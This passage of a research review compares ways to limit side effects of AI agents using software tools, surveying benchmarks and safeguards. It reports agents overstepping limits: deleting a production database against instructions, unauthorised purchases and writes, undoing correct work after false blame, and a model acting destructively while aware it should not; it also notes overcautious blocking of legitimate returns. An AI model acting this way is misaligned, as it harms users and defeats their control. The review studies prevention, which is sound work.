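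Shah's objection is convincing if "catastrophe" covers anything people might find terrible. Turner's reply is stronger if "catastrophe" means an AI taking away people's ability to get what they want, since an agent can avoid gaining power without knowing what people want. The Go program gains no power in either case, so Turner's method would allow it in both.

Krakovna told AXRP that it may not matter much whether a penalty is free of values. This raises the question of why designers shouldn't learn people's values in full and drop the penalty. Krakovna was unsure, but suggested that a reward function with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

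An experiment could show how much information about values a penalty needs. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning the penalty from many tasks, with separate parameters for the task and its side effects, hoping that the side-effect parameters would transfer to new tasks. Researchers could ask people to rate the harm between before-and-after scenes from kitchens and offices, learn a distance between scenes from those ratings, and use it to predict ratings for workshops and computer files. Some pairs should have the same final scene but differ in whether the owner gave permission. Others should include a replaced heirloom, or a user whose tastes have changed.

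The worst-case argument needs an upper bound on harm, so a high correlation with the ratings would not be enough. The researchers should fix $L$ on the first set of tasks and count how often the harm in the second set exceeds $L$ times the distance. They should also train a full model of people's values on the same ratings. If harm rarely exceeds the bound, even with far fewer ratings than the full model needs to predict harm, limiting change is easier than learning values. If the bound needs just as many ratings, the designer might as well use the full model.

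## Third disagreement: is limiting change enough for agents that use software tools?

These questions are easier to test with agents that work through software. When a language model edits a file, moves a meeting or updates a database, a program can log each change exactly and replay it later. Researchers can then count how often an agent makes changes its task did not require.

Such changes already happen in real use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases suggest that the designer could penalise every change the user did not authorise, instead of measuring how far an agent moves the world from a baseline.

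### Counting unauthorised changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, a request, a test of whether the agent fulfilled it, and a list of the writes that the user authorised. A write is any successful call that changes the state, such as sending an email or cancelling a meeting. If $W$ is the set of writes the agent made and $A$ the set of authorised writes, the collateral damage is

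$$\text{CD} = W \setminus A$$

that is, everything in $W$ that is not in $A$. The only addition to the user's list is a bookkeeping rule, which lets the agent mark an email as read if it also replies to it, forwards it or files it.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models replied, then added a comment to an internal ticket about the same fault. The reply fulfils the request, but the comment is collateral damage. A program identifies the damage by replaying the agent's writes and comparing them with the list, so nobody has to judge the result.

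In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, but Alice sent two emails with that subject. The list for these tasks is empty because the agent is instructed to ask in such cases, so any write it makes before asking counts as damage.

Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

| Measure | Share of runs |
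|---|---|
| Agent met the goal | 89.2% |
| Collateral damage, all runs | 15.2% |
| Collateral damage, runs that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Collateral damage, ambiguous tasks | 38.8% |
| Collateral damage, all other tasks | 8.4% |
| Collateral damage visible outside the organisation | 7.6% |

The 12.8% figure can mislead because ambiguous tasks have no goal to test, so every run on them counts as successful, even when the agent guessed. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with damage. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

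The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Several of their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro caused damage in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Models that were equally good at the tasks could have very different damage rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused damage in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

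Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low damage rate, but it ended 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks with a question instead of doing the work, more often than any other model. Other models showed a similar tradeoff when the researchers told them to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. In a test of three models on 115 tasks, this instruction cut the damage rate by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

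### Permission compared with harm and distance

SABench measures permission rather than harm or distance. If an agent guesses which email to forward, the run counts as damaged even when the guess is right and the user gets what they wanted. Deleting the only copy of a report doesn't count as damage if the user authorised it, even if they later regret it.

The worst-case argument can still justify a penalty on unauthorised writes. If the specified reward already accounts for everything an authorised write does, and each unauthorised write can lower utility by at most $L$, then the total loss is at most $L$ times the number of unauthorised writes. The delivery robot is already exempt from the penalty for moving the box, and a list of permitted changes extends that exemption to everything the user asked for.

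Such a list protects the vase even if nobody thought of the vase when writing it, because breaking the vase is not on the list. But moving the rug is not on the list either, so dragging it one centimetre is penalised as much as breaking the vase. A robot whose long route disturbs the rug would therefore take the shorter route and break the vase, as it would under total variation distance.

People do not always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing SABench's own labels, and they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases and in the remaining six would have allowed a write that the benchmark counts as damage. The overall damage rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3% under a looser rule that lets an agent do anything to an item the user authorised it to change in some way.

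### Harm during successful tasks

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) test for harm itself. They began with 200 coding tasks that already had tests of correctness. A language model slightly changed the instructions, either leaving something unspecified or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a program to detect one particular harm. An agent then tried the new task. Unless the agent both passed the original test and caused the harm, the model revised the instructions and the harm test, for up to five attempts. This produced 1,046 tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that language-model judges rated highest.

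In one task, the agent must write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The altered instructions add that rerunning the script should not append the same material twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger models that had not been used to build the benchmark. A run is a harmful success if it passes the correctness test but causes the harm, and a safe success if it passes without causing the harm.

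| Model | Correct | Harmful success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These rates do not measure how often coding agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which some agent caused harm. They do show that stronger models often make the same mistakes as the weaker models used to find the tasks. Some tasks may also be faulty. Annotators reviewed a sample of 25 and judged 84% valid. On the other hand, each test checks for only one harm in the final state, so it misses any other damage, as well as temporary harms, such as an agent opening a private file to everyone and later restricting it again.

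### Damage after false accusations

A user's request sometimes seems to invite the damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. Each begins with correct work that the agent has either just completed or inherited with a record of the reasons behind it. The agent then receives a false accusation. It cannot access the systems containing the facts that would refute the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

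For example, an infrastructure lead blames a website's certificate setting for a security error and asks the agent to fix the problem. The setting is correct, and removing it would disable encrypted connections. A program measures the harm by replaying 60 connections to the site, which all succeed if the agent keeps the setting and all fail if the agent removes it.

Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with files and run commands. The share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. In more than half of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence for leaving the work alone.

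A list of permitted changes is hard to apply here because the accusation doesn't name a remedy, and an agent could read "sort it out" as permission to remove the setting. A penalty for departing from the working state would apply whatever the message means. But all the accusations in CAVE-Bench are false, so an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score, and the benchmark cannot show whether such a penalty would also stop an agent from fixing real faults.

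The researchers also tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each in four programs like Claude Code. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs.

| Safeguard | What it restricts | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions require new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work | Change from a trusted state | 13.2% |
| The software blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | Irreversible change without evidence or permission | 11.9% |
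| The software does this only after the agent appears to accept false blame or overlook evidence | Irreversible change after a warning sign | 10.8% |

### Restricting what cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that each software tool come with a declaration of how far its effects can be reversed. They cite relative reachability as an earlier approach to the same concern, but classify individual calls instead of counting reachable states. Their classes run from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 only if the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. The agent must have a complete record of that state and the authority to restore it without help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. For example, deleting a public message doesn't undo it, because people may already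 have read it.

The scheme restricts irreversibility, and Waghmare and Sufi stress that it does not replace permission or a judgement of severity. By default, their software asks the user before any action in R2 or above. On 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The classes therefore didn't reduce interruptions, but they did help when attackers had planted instructions for the agent. The software would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 cases that the researchers could trace, and the simpler rule in 18.

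The classes are hard to assign. The registry covers 536 tools, and its initial ratings were drafted with AI assistance. One author reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher.

Undoing an action can also do damage. Suppose an agent adds a table to a database and a colleague then enters a row in it. If the agent deletes the table, the database looks as it did before the agent acted, but the colleague's work is gone. A measure of whether the starting state is reachable would count the deletion as a complete recovery. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in files and databases, restoring the earlier version erased later changes in the same way.

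*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks actions that are hard to undo. For each call that would change something, the program uses a hand-written table of inverses to look for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. Each step has a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence takes the lowest of these, so steps that score 0.99 and 0.81 give a sequence score of 0.81. The program blocks any call that has no complete inverse or whose reversing sequence scores below 0.80.

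The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, average task reward rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for four of the models and fell for the other two. It improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. One reason is that, on the shop tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which a customer may legitimately want. One model's average reward on those tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

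POLAR blocks every call below its threshold, whatever the benefit, whereas a large enough task reward can outweigh a weighted penalty. POLAR's gains on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, a version that blocked almost every change improved one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward does not measure how much harm the method prevented.

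### Training agents to avoid damage

Developers can train the model to avoid certain calls instead of blocking them from outside. *Small agents should know what their tools do* labels each tool by whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or does something destructive, such as paying money or deleting data. The paper's scoring restricts change and also accounts for irreversibility and permission. An agent fails a task if it changes something unrelated to the goal, and it must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call.

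The researchers trained small models on office tools, then tested them on an online shop whose tools the models had never seen. In 498 office tasks, training on examples of correct behaviour reduced the main model's unconfirmed destructive calls from 94 to none. In 547 shop tasks, however, such calls rose from 7 to between 24 and 37, depending on the training examples, even though the model completed more tasks. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training reduced the number to 19, still more than the 7 before training.

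Developers of the largest models publish less detailed measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in workplace software. According to Tenten, a website for software developers, OpenAI's test of computer use found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of cases for Sol and 2.4% for Astra.

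OpenAI gives unauthorised transactions, excessive access and data loss as examples of destructive actions. The first two concern permission and the third concerns harm, so the overall result does not show which kind of restriction the model learned. The system card also notes that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Running Astra on VeriHarm-Bench and CAVE-Bench, where Sol did poorly, would give clearer evidence.

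Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that it was doing something it shouldn't. If so, teaching a model to recognise damage may not be enough to prevent it. This fits the CAVE-Bench runs in which models cited the evidence and then ignored it.

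### A general penalty or a list of permitted changes

The three criteria can give different answers about the same action.

| Action | Size of the change | Can the agent undo it? | Did the user permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout a program, as asked | Large | Yes | Yes |
| Process a return that a customer requested | Small | Often not | Yes |
| Forward one of two similar emails without asking | Small | No | No |
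| Add an unrequested comment to an internal ticket | Small | Mostly | No |
| Remove a working certificate setting after "sort it out" | Small | The setting, but not the failed connections | Unclear |

Of all the actions in the table, renaming the variable is the safest, but a penalty on the amount of data changed would discourage it most. A penalty on irreversibility would discourage the return. A list of permitted changes handles both correctly because it uses the user's request to determine which changes are acceptable, which neither penalty does.

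Supporters of a general penalty argue that it covers changes nobody thought to list. This is a strong argument against lists of forbidden changes, such as Weld and Etzioni's constraints. It is weaker against a list of permitted changes, because an agent with that list must leave everything else alone. If somebody forgets to include a permitted change, the agent usually asks a needless question or leaves the task unfinished.

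But somebody has to write a new list of permitted changes for every request. SABench includes a list written for each task. In ordinary use, a program would have to infer the list from the user's words, and would face the same ambiguities as the agent. This is even harder in software development, where a single command can change thousands of files. A list can also permit too much. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has authorised deletions in general, but perhaps not the deletion of the only copy of a contract. A penalty on irreversible loss can distinguish that file from a duplicate, unlike a list that permits "deleting files in this folder".

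The two approaches can also work together. Permission could determine which changes count, while a measure of severity determines how much. Rabanser and colleagues score agents in a similar way:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent adds stray comments in 20% of its runs (severity 0.25), and another deletes a customer database in 5% of its runs (severity 1). Both score 0.95, although most companies would much prefer the first. To reflect that preference, the scale would have to extend well beyond 1, and somebody would again have to judge how bad different changes are. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average can hide rare catastrophes.

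The evidence so far favours starting with what the user has permitted when a request is specific, since the clearest failures of general penalties involve changes that users asked for. When a request is broad or ambiguous, it is less clear what the user has permitted, so a penalty on irreversible loss is more useful. None of these studies trained the same agent with each kind of penalty and compared the results.

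### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could train copies of one model on the same office tasks, with the same task reward but different penalties. The first penalty would be for the distance between the final state and the state that would have resulted if the copy had not acted, the second for changes the copy could not undo, and the third for writes outside a list of permitted changes. The fourth would depend on both whether a change was permitted and how severe it was. Two more copies would serve as controls, one with no penalty and one that refused almost every change. POLAR's results show why the second control is needed.

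The researchers would then test all the copies on tools none of them had used, such as those for a shop, a hospital's appointment system and a code repository. In these tests the agents would receive only the user's request and the tool descriptions, without a list of permitted changes, because an ordinary user would not write one. The tasks should include cases in which the criteria conflict: irreversible actions that the user requested, harmless changes that nobody requested, and broad permission that could lead to a serious loss. They should also include both true and false accusations, so that an agent could not do well just by changing nothing.

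People who did not know which agent had made each change would rate the harm. The researchers would set the penalty weights using the office tasks alone, then compare agents that completed similar shares of the new tasks. If the agent trained on distance or irreversibility caused less harm with the new tools, a general penalty would have covered harms that nobody had listed. If the agent trained on permission did better, it would have learned to infer the limits of a request in an unfamiliar setting. If every agent went back to making unconfirmed payments, as the small models did in the online shop, training would not be enough, and the software would have to enforce the limits.
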